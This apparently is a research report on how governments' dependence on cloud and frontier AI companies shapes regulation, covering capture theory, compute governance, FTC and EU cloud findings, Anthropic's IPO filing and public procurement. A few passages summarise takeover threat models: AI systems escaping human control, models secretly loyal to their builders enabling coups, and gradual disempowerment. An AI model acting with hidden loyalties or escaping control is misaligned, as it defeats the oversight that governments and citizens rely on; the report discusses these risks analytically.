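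The theory also implies that the same company poses different risks to different regulators. A European agency might have to worry that Washington will cut off its cloud in retaliation for a regulation, while an American agency would not. Governments can also retaliate with tariffs, and owning data centres would not protect the targeted country from those.

Foreign regulators can still make it harder for companies to escape their rules. Farrell and Newman (2015), in *Structuring Power*, identify two methods: extending a law's reach beyond the country's borders and changing other countries' rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act is an example of the first, since Apple or Google cannot avoid it by moving an office and would have to give up European customers to do so.

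*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies political economist Susan Strange's older and broader idea of structural power to AI. Those who control finance, chips, cloud platforms and standards shape the choices available to everyone else. By this account, a country could use AI widely and still have little say over how it develops. Herrera presents this as a framework for future research and does not test it.

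### Regulation that serves the regulated

Structural power explains why a government might do too little, but economists also have an explanation for why it might do the wrong thing. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which even the largest firm lacks. An industry can use that power to keep out competitors, and would often prefer this to a cash subsidy because newcomers would claim a share of the cash.

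Stigler tested the idea on weight limits for American trucks, which began competing with railways in the 1920s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck that served only one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but allowed only 7,000 pounds for one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. In the early 1930s, states had looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer and trucks therefore less of a threat, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks.

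Something similar could happen in AI, because expensive safety tests burden start-ups more than large developers. But the tests could also be necessary, and a large developer that supports them could be sincere. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. Stigler himself found that politics does not always favor large firms. When the United States gave oil refiners import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%.

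This theory is usually called regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research distinguishes a broad sense of the term, in which special interests influence any kind of state action, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them.

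Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a book on regulatory capture, define it more strictly. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires regulation to move consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. By this definition, a government that drops a rule because it privately fears for its cloud services is not captured unless the supplier did something to cause the fear.

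Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists allege capture far more often than they prove it. A favourite piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated the industry. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what Olney predicted, not what the commission did. They also warn that a regulation's long life doesn't prove the industry wants it, because public support or the difficulty of changing laws could explain its survival equally well.

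Proving capture also requires a measure of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims that legislatures have written into law. This works better for platforms than for frontier AI, where many countries have passed few laws against which to judge regulators. Capture is a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when a regulation does more harm than good, and weak when the regulation still does good but less than it could, so abolishing a weakly captured regulation would leave the public worse off. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer than weak capture.

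### When the firm knows more than the regulator

A regulator can end up following a company's advice without bad intent on either side. Developers know how they trained their models, what the models did in tests and which safeguards failed, and an agency that doesn't know these things has to ask. The problem is older than AI. *Revising state theory* (Block, 1987) recounts how the US Federal Trade Commission asked 345 large companies for their 1973 profits by product line, and 117 of them refused and went to court to stop the commission from demanding the figures.

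Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that ignorance and capture are reasons to avoid special laws for AI. Legislators cannot predict the technology, agencies turn to the industry for help, and the resulting rules protect the companies already in the market. Dickinson would rather let judges apply general law, such as negligence and fraud law, to each new case.

Relying on lawsuits would reduce the opportunities to lobby for a favourable statute, but the developer would still know more than the court, which, like a regulator, needs the developer's evidence and experts who can interpret it. Lawsuits also mostly follow harm, so they are a poor safeguard against accidents that no company could pay for. The state could instead employ people who can examine models themselves, but this costs money, and the companies can offer those people much higher salaries.

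### Users as allies of the firm

Large technology firms also have hundreds of millions of people who use and like their products every day, which most railways and banks did not. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call the resulting influence "platform power". People depend on an electricity company but do not love it, so they want the state to keep its prices down. Lego is a product they love but could manage without. Users both depend on and love a platform such as Amazon or Google, so politicians hesitate to regulate it for fear of angering them.

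The article's surveys fit this only loosely. In early 2018, 56% of American adults wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if it limited freedom of information, and only 39% wanted the government to do so. This shows more trust in companies than in government on one sensitive subject, but it is little evidence of whether people would object to a competition law.

Culpepper and Thelen expect users to abandon their alliance with a platform when its interests openly conflict with theirs, or when events make them think as citizens instead of customers. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large technology firms. The European Parliament was already working on a data protection law that few people had noticed. Public attention to the law then rose sharply, and anger over the revelations helped strengthen it.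 Facebook faced a similar backlash in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained its users' data. In one American poll, 56% of people named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least.

Platforms can also try to mobilise their users. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California* describes how Google used its own services to campaign among Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Culpepper and Thelen expect such campaigns to work better on legislators than on courts and independent agencies, which are less exposed to public opinion.

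Platform power probably matters little for government clouds, since few citizens know or care which company stores their tax records. It could matter a great deal for AI chatbots, because many users would notice if a regulator made ChatGPT worse.

### How dependence and concentration can help governments

Large suppliers may also make regulation easier, though all of these theories treat them as an obstacle. A regulator can monitor seven gatekeepers more closely than seven hundred small platforms. A government that spends billions on cloud services can write audits and exit rights into its contracts without passing a law. It can also fine companies that operate on its territory, search their offices or seize their equipment.

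These advantages have limits. Companies that depend on government contracts still resist interference in their affairs, as Block observed in the 1970s. A ministry also has leverage only while it can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, so a long contract or a difficult migration weakens its position. Control over territory helps a state most when the company has valuable operations there. The United States has jurisdiction over the headquarters and much of the engineering, while a small customer state may have only a sales office.

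The case is strongest for frontier AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing more easily than data or algorithms, because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and deny them to particular users, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with nuclear materials. Each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Regulators could therefore concentrate on the five to ten largest firms.

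Belfield proposes that companies tell the government before a training run that exceeds a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ calculations. They would also report on their security, disclose large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A regulator could later require advance approval and inspect the data centres. A company that refused would lose access to advanced chips.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make less sense if more computing stopped producing better models, or developers learned to do the same work with much less computing or across many scattered sites. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models have already come close to the best on some measures. A threshold that catches the most expensive training run may therefore miss a dangerous model trained cheaply a year later.

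The other difficulty is that the United States and a few allies control the chips and could withhold them. A government that only rents computing could not, although it could still ban a model from sale in its own market. Concentration thus helps some governments much more than others, and it gives power to the companies as well as the regulator. Breaking up the large providers would reduce the companies' power but could also make secret training runs harder to find.

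### Stopping a dangerous model

The ability to stop a supplier matters most when its model could cause a catastrophe. Belfield mentions models that help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. A law might let a regulator halt such a model, but the threat of a halt will not deter a developer that believes the government cannot do without its products.

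Under the decision rule, a government that regulates risks losing a service. If it halts a model that its own offices rely on, the loss is certain. At €20 million a day, the halt costs €1.2 billion if the government can switch to an alternative in 60 days and €7.3 billion if it needs a year. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that the model will cause a disaster costing €100 billion. The expected benefit of halting it is then €2 billion, which justifies the halt if switching takes 60 days but not if it takes a year. The developer can do the same calculation, and has less reason to be careful if it knows the regulator will hesitate.

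Some halts avoid this problem. Stopping the training of a new model leaves existing services running. A regulator can also withdraw one model while ministries go back to an older version or use a competitor's, perhaps on the same cloud. The problem is serious when many public services already depend on the model, or when a company ignores the order until the only remaining penalty is to suspend the company. Even then, a government that sees disaster coming might accept almost any disruption, much as investors lose their veto in wartime in Block's account. But by the time the danger is that obvious, halting the model may not be enough.

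*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey one leader or be secretly loyal to the people who built them. The risk would be greatest if one company or government had far better systems than anyone else.

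This requires AI that can replace much of a state's workforce, and a lead large enough that rivals cannot respond. Competition between several developers makes such a lead less likely, and armies do not have to give a single supplier control of their weapons. Inspectors could also check models for hidden loyalties, which is easier with a few models than with thousands, although nobody has a reliable way to rule them out.

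Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. If AI did most of the work, a state could get its revenue mainly from the owners of AI systems and would have less reason to listen to anyone else. This extends Block's argument, since the state would depend on a few companies instead of investors in general.

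Critics can reply that people would still have votes, and could use them to tax the companies or distribute shares in them more widely. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil. The argument also assumes that AI will replace most human work and that institutions will not adapt in time. Neither is certain, and evidence about today's cloud contracts cannot establish either.

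### What each theory predicts

*Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) recommends studying structural and instrumental power together, because each can explain outcomes that the other cannot. The table gives a test for each theory.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | Governments that would take longest to switch regulate their suppliers least, even without lobbying | Dependent governments regulate as strictly as others |
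| Mutual dependence | Large markets win more concessions from a firm than small ones | A firm yields no more to the EU than to a small state |
| Regulatory capture | Firms press for rules that favour them, and the final text follows their proposals at the public's expense | Firms lobby hard and still lose |
| Dependence on expertise | Agencies with their own technical staff depart further from firms' advice | Staffing makes no difference |
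| Platform power | Popular services escape regulation until a scandal turns users against them | Strict rules on popular services pass without public anger |
| Weaponised interdependence | Foreign customers lose services because of orders from the home state | Firms withdraw mainly for their own commercial reasons |
| Concentration as an aid to oversight | Regulators find and correct problems sooner where there are few suppliers | Large suppliers conceal problems or ignore orders |

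A weak AI law in a country that relies on American clouds could result from fear, lobbying, ignorance or a belief among legislators that a stricter law would do more harm than good. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If dependence is the cause, a government should become more willing to regulate after it finds a second supplier, even if the companies lobby as much as before.

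## Market investigations and ownership data

A government can change cloud supplier only if another company has computing power to rent out. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies do not control everything that runs on their machines. Their influence over AI developers depends on contracts, and their influence over governments depends on how easily those governments can switch suppliers.

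### Who owns the chips and who uses them

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI has to estimate who owns them. It starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other chip makers report, works out how many chips they delivered, and divides these among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' research. To add different chips together, it compares each one's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. For example, a recent Google chip that is about 2.3 times as fast counts as about 2.3 H100s.

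Top speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a particular job. Epoch AI also counts chips from delivery, which can be months before a data centre has them running, and its figure for China excludes smuggled chips. It is especially unsure how many Nvidia chips most of the hyperscalers bought before 2024, so the rise from 63% to 71% is less certain than the finding that five companies own most of the total.

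Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these figures, attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer. The 71% therefore measures who could switch the machines off and does not show who decides what they compute. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the database, although they use a great deal of computing power.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) separately estimates how much AI computing the frontier developers use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which corresponds to about 1.7 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. That gives OpenAI 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%, and the frontier teams at Google and Meta had perhaps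 another 15%. The computing that cloud providers use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers might add 5%. Together, the five developers probably used less than half.

Epoch AI calls this estimate more tentative than its usual work. The weakest part is the assumption that the frontier teams at Google and Meta use about half of the computing power their parent companies own. Much of the remaining computing power probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

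Frontier developers' share of AI computing is also growing. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and both keep quadrupling each year while the world total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. For now, a law limited to frontier developers would not cover most AI computing, but one that applied to the five owners would, including many machines used only to rank advertisements.

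### What the partnership contracts contained

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies without accusing them of anything. The companies supplied contracts and internal documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff blacked out names and many numbers to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term.

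According to press reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by then, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares reportedly carried no votes. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. More than one partnership also gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue. Some companies mentioned in their documents that the cloud company might one day buy the developer outright, though others were less keen on the idea.

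The contracts gave cloud companies influence through means other than votes. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its direct customers. Such terms restrict the developer but also protect a ministry that buys the model through its existing cloud account.

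Anthropic had publicly agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, while OpenAI had promised to spend billions with Microsoft, though the exact amount was not public. At least one cloud company said publicly that its investment was unrelated to such spending, because different teams negotiated the two. Internal documents suggest the two were connected. One cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

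Another document supports the theory that a company with several uses for its machines takes less risk in building them. The cloud company expected to recover the cost of the machines even if its partner ran out of money, because it could rent them to someone else or use them itself.

Cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. At least one tracked its partner's weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One valued its partnership because it showed, years ahead, what AI developers would need from data centres. In return, developers got engineering help and discounts, which were sometimes much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. The FTC had to issue legal orders to see information that some cloud companies received routinely, so a firm with several roles can know far more about a frontier developer than the developer's regulator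 does.

FTC staff worried that a cloud company might withhold computing power from developers other than its partner. They had evidence that it was scarce, since one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts. They did not report that any company had deliberately cut off a partner's rival, and they left the effect on competition outside the study's scope.

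Two of the FTC's commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from its chapter on possible future effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick look at three partnerships between five companies could not support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He also called AI possibly the most significant challenge yet to the large technology firms and urged the FTC to stop them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers.

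Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shares these objections and also asks whether contracts between the companies could include terms that restrict speech in consumer products. Holyoak presents this as a subject for future study, not an FTC finding. The objection to speculation is fair, but it does not affect the description of the contracts, which is based on the companies' own documents.

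### How the terms had changed by late 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 revealed the companies and amounts involved in some of these arrangements. Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its convertible loans to Anthropic into shares. The 12% cap on its stake still applies because Amazon chose not to waive it. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* describes the cap as a limit on converting those loans, which may explain how Amazon's total holding can exceed 12%.

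Press estimates of Amazon's investment differ mostly because of timing. Infobae and Hindustan Times both give a total of up to $33 billion when they include money Amazon has promised.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect and remove most of the board. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares that generally become ordinary voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

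Still, the shares give Amazon and Google a large financial interest in how governments treat Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculates that every $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, whose stake equalled roughly 5% of Amazon's market value just before the listing. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon recorded pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. A rule that hurt Claude's sales would therefore hurt Amazon even if it did not affect Amazon's own models.

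Spending commitments have grown much faster than ownership stakes. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's minimum payments at $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, on top of the $110 billion it promised Amazon. Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives. The commitment to Google is about 40 times the one known in January 2025.

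Anthropic also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Hindustan Times reports. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Anthropic's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, so the minimum payments to the three clouds are about 31% of the total. These other suppliers make Anthropic less dependent on any single cloud, but it told investors that moving work to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

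Cloud providers are also an important sales channel for Anthropic. They accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Clubic puts the share at about 44% for the first nine months, which implies that it fell below 44% in the third quarter. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but it suggests that direct sales can grow at least as fast as sales through cloud providers. Reuters calculated that in 2025 the providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar they sold for Anthropic.

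Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, though later investment has probably reduced that percentage. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026.

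The FTC studied three pairs of companies. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both buying from all three large clouds. That gives both developers more room to bargain, but most of their alternatives are the same few companies. A government worried about Amazon's hold over Anthropic can take some comfort from Google's presence, but it would have to deal with both companies in its own cloud contracts.

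### Cloud investigations in Brussels and London

AWS and Azure do not meet the numerical thresholds of the Digital Markets Act, so the European Commission had to investigate them before it could designate them as gatekeepers. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the financial test, so the shortfall must be in the number of users. One contract with a tax office may serve millions of citizens, but few of them have an account with the company that hosts the office's website.

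The European Commission set up a joint team with the Dutch competition authority and collected evidence from business customers, competitors and others. The results so far appear in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). AWS and Azure have been the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU for years. Their capacity and investment seem to have grown well beyond those of competitors, and customers appear to face high switching costs.

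In its June findings, the Commission also considers the companies' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in cloud procurement, and believes that AWS and Azure keep much of the new demand that AI creates. This is the most direct official support so far for the idea that one of these companies' roles strengthens another. For example, a ministry that chooses a cloud for a particular AI model may also end up keeping its databases there.

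The announcement gives no figures on how often AI was the deciding factor in a contract, and some of the evidence came from competitors who would benefit from a designation. The effect may also be narrower than it sounds, because Claude is available on all three large clouds and customers therefore have little reason to choose one over another to get it. Its availability could still be a strong reason to choose any of the three over a smaller European provider that cannot offer it.

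AWS replied that competition in Europe is healthy and complained about overlapping regulations, according to CNA. Microsoft said regulators were ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. Microsoft would gain if Google had the same duties, but its argument has some force. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing by Epoch AI's estimate, more than any other company, and has a leading model of its own. If AI decides cloud contracts, Google is well placed to win more of them. However, the law requires an entrenched position, and Google Cloud is still in third place.

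CNA's sources expected the Commission to designate both services and to add new conditions to the existing gatekeeper duties. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. A separate investigation is examining whether the current duties, which the EU wrote mainly with consumer platforms in mind, can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

Britain's CMA had reached a similar view of the market in July 2025, after an inquiry of nearly two years. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google well behind. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. The CMA blamed technical differences between clouds and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft weakened competition by making some of its software more expensive to run on other companies' clouds.

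Satisfied customers also stay with their supplier, so low switching does not prove that customers are trapped. The finding about Microsoft's software is harder to explain by satisfaction. It is also relevant to governments, because a public body that already uses Windows and Microsoft's databases may pay more to run them on a competitor's machines.

### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a hundred equal firms score 100. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated when they review mergers. CNA gives worldwide cloud shares of 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud in early 2026:

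28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421

The other 37% of the market would add very little if many small companies shared it, and most if a few companies nearly as large as Google did. Two companies with 14% each and one with 9% would add 473 points, for a total of 1,894. The worldwide cloud market is therefore probably below the American mark, but not far below it.

For a customer who considers only the three largest clouds good enough, the market consists of three companies. Their shares of the three-company total are about 44%, 33% and 22%, which gives an HHI of roughly 3,580. In Britain, AWS and Microsoft each have a share of at least 30%, so those two alone contribute at least 1,800 points to the HHI.

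The calculation for AI models is even more sensitive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, took usage shares from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%, which gives an HHI of 1,149. Akimitsu also grouped frontier models by country and got 5,539. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is based on the number of models released, not usage, and covers only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026.

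The table compares like with like. The country figures for OpenRouter usage and for 2025 releases follow from the shares that Akimitsu gives.

| What is measured | HHI by company | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | about 5,445 |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 | about 4,040 |
| Frontier models released in January–July 2026 | – | 5,539 |

Both kinds of data broadly show that many companies make competitive models, but nearly all of them are Chinese or American. A software firm willing to use any of these models has plenty of choice, but a defence ministry worried that Washington or Beijing could give orders to its supplier has much less, because switching from one American developer to another leaves it exposed to the same government.

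OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers choose among models through one service, whereas most people who use ChatGPT go directly to OpenAI and many companies buy Claude through a cloud account. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figures come from a single platform. They probably overstate the use of cheap models and understate the position of the leading American ones.

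A high HHI does not prove that a company can raise prices or ignore its customers, either. As Akimitsu points out, a company may have won a large share by being good. The index also leaves out switching costs. A market split equally between two cloud companies scores 5,000 whether customers can leave in a day or need three years, and that difference matters more to a government than the score.

Akimitsu finds the highest concentration further up the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and advanced chip packaging 8,100. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The large cloud companies therefore depend on these suppliers. ASML gives Europe some leverage, but using it would also cut off the chips that Europe's own data centres need.

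These suppliers threaten their customers more by refusing supply than by raising prices. If a material accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only 0.01% to the cost of the chip, but nobody can make the chip without it. Cloud services are similarly a small part of many ministries' budgets, but losing them for a week could do more damage than years of high prices.

### What open-weight Chinese models change

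Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers for 33%. Excluding the Chinese models leaves about a third of that market. Each remaining company's share roughly triples, so its contribution to the HHI rises about ninefold. A developer with 10% of all usage, for instance, contributes 100 points in the full market and more than 900 in the smaller one.

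Whether a government should exclude open-weight models depends on which risk it wants to reduce. A ministry that downloads one can run it in its own building or on any cloud with suitable chips, and no foreign company or state can remotely disable the copy. These models are therefore a useful fallback if an American developer refuses service. However, the developer of an open-weight model can stop releasing new versions, and the ministry has to check the model for security flaws and political bias. The ministry also needs computers, and if it rents them from one of the five largest owners, it has changed its model supplier but still depends on one of those owners for computing.

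The Commission cannot recall copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded, which protects customers but limits regulators. It could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from its own service and ask cloud companies to stop hosting downloaded copies. That request would work best if a few companies still controlled most of the computing, but competition authorities are trying to reduce that concentration.

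## Procurement records

Estimates of what British public bodies spend on hyperscale cloud range from about £1 billion to nearly £10 billion a year, depending on what they include. There is much clearer evidence that nearly all of these bodies buy it. The United States publishes more about individual contracts, including offers that let federal agencies use leading AI models for a dollar a year. Spending is only a rough guide to dependence, because a cheap service can be harder to replace than an expensive one.

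### British spending

The research firm Tussell matches published contracts with the spending records of more than 1,000 public bodies, according to its *Tech Titans Webinar 2025* (2025). Each year it ranks the 150 technology companies that receive the most public money. Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet* used Tussell's data to show that 95% of some 1,100 bodies bought hyperscale cloud in the financial year 2023/24, or 99% if software that runs on a hyperscaler's machines is included. The buyers included 21 of 22 government departments, 270 of 271 health service organisations and 55 of 64 police agencies.

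Computer Weekly puts the total at £9.9 billion, or 55% of what the 150 companies received, which is almost certainly far too high as a measure of cloud spending. Public bodies mostly buy cloud services through resellers and consultancies such as Softcat and Capgemini, so AWS is the only hyperscaler that clearly appears in the data under its own name. Computer Weekly identified about 30 of these resellers and consultancies from their accreditations and counted everything public bodies paid them, including fees for consultants. It also counted IBM and Oracle as hyperscalers. However, it left out suppliers below the top 150, which receive about 16% of technology spending.

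By this method the Ministry of Defence alone spent £1.09 billion. The government estimates that it spends around £1 billion a year in total on computing power and data storage, according to *Launch of new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme*, a December 2026 announcement by DCMS, the ministry responsible for digital government. That figure seems to leave out office software such as Microsoft 365. Overcounting affects the 95% figure less, though a council that hired only consultants from a reseller could still count as a cloud customer.

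Newer figures suggest that spending is growing. Pollard (2026) reports in *Public Sector Cloud Market Analysis 2026* that the yearly value of new government cloud contracts rose from £1.7 billion to £2.6 billion in four years, an increase of 23% after inflation. These figures count the full value of contracts that may run for several years. techUK's *Only one of the government’s 12 key tech suppliers is UK-based* (2026) reports that government payments to 12 "strategic" technology suppliers, including AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, were on course to grow 6% to £5.5 billion in 2025/26.

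AWS and Microsoft may supply as much as 80% of the British government's cloud services, according to Chi Onwurah, chair of parliament's technology committee. She told Bloomberg that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians*, 2026).

### FedRAMP and the models agencies can use

A US federal agency has to approve the security of a cloud service before using it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies share most of this work. The provider chooses a security level based on how much harm a breach could do, and hires an outside assessor to test its controls. Once FedRAMP has certified the service, each agency can use the same evidence to decide for itself whether to approve it.

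FedRAMP is now replacing much of the paperwork with measurements. Under a process called 20x, providers supply data on security outcomes that software can check. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that nearly 100 companies have entered the process. The old low, moderate and high levels correspond to Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A is for providers just starting out. Perplexity, a young AI search company, was the first to earn a full Class C certificate, so the reform may weaken one of the large providers' advantages.

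Faster approval could also mean weaker checks. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) points out that companies pay their own assessors, and that FedRAMP was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

The table lists the main frontier models. The certification information comes from FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The cloud column gives the main routes the companies had announced by mid-2025. Government clouds often receive new versions later than commercial ones.

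| Models | Government clouds, mid-2025 | FedRAMP 20x, November 2026 | Federal discount, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Microsoft's Azure Government | ChatGPT has a pilot Class C certificate | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | AWS GovCloud and Google Cloud | In progress | 40% off usage |
| Google's Gemini | Google Cloud | Gemini for Government has a pilot Class B certificate | $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 |

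A model without its own 20x certificate may still be available through a cloud that FedRAMP approved under the older process. Agencies can buy Claude this way, though the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use.

### The Pentagon's shared contract

In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft alone for a large cloud contract called JEDI. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon dropped the contract in 2021. In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) reports that JWCC covers data from unclassified to top secret. The four companies have separate contracts under a shared $9 billion ceiling and compete for individual orders.

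By June 2026 the Pentagon had placed 205 orders with a total lifetime value of just over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* gives a lower figure of more than $3.9 billion. The higher figure may include later years that the Pentagon can still cancel.

In September 2026, the Pentagon asked for bids on UCM Core, the successor to its present cloud contract. UCM Core could be worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, 2.4 times the present contract's ceiling. The Pentagon expects to award it between July and September 2027. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reports that only US-based hyperscale providers can compete, though smaller companies will have a separate route into the wider programme. Bidders must help customers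 transfer their data, which should make switching providers easier. In the draft terms, the Pentagon also asked for AI at every classification level, which could favour hyperscalers with strong models or partners.

### AI for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole federal government through its OneGov programme. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered each agency a year's access for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. xAI followed with Grok for 42 cents. ChatGPT had previously cost $191 per user a year, according to a GSA spokesperson cited in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000 a year.

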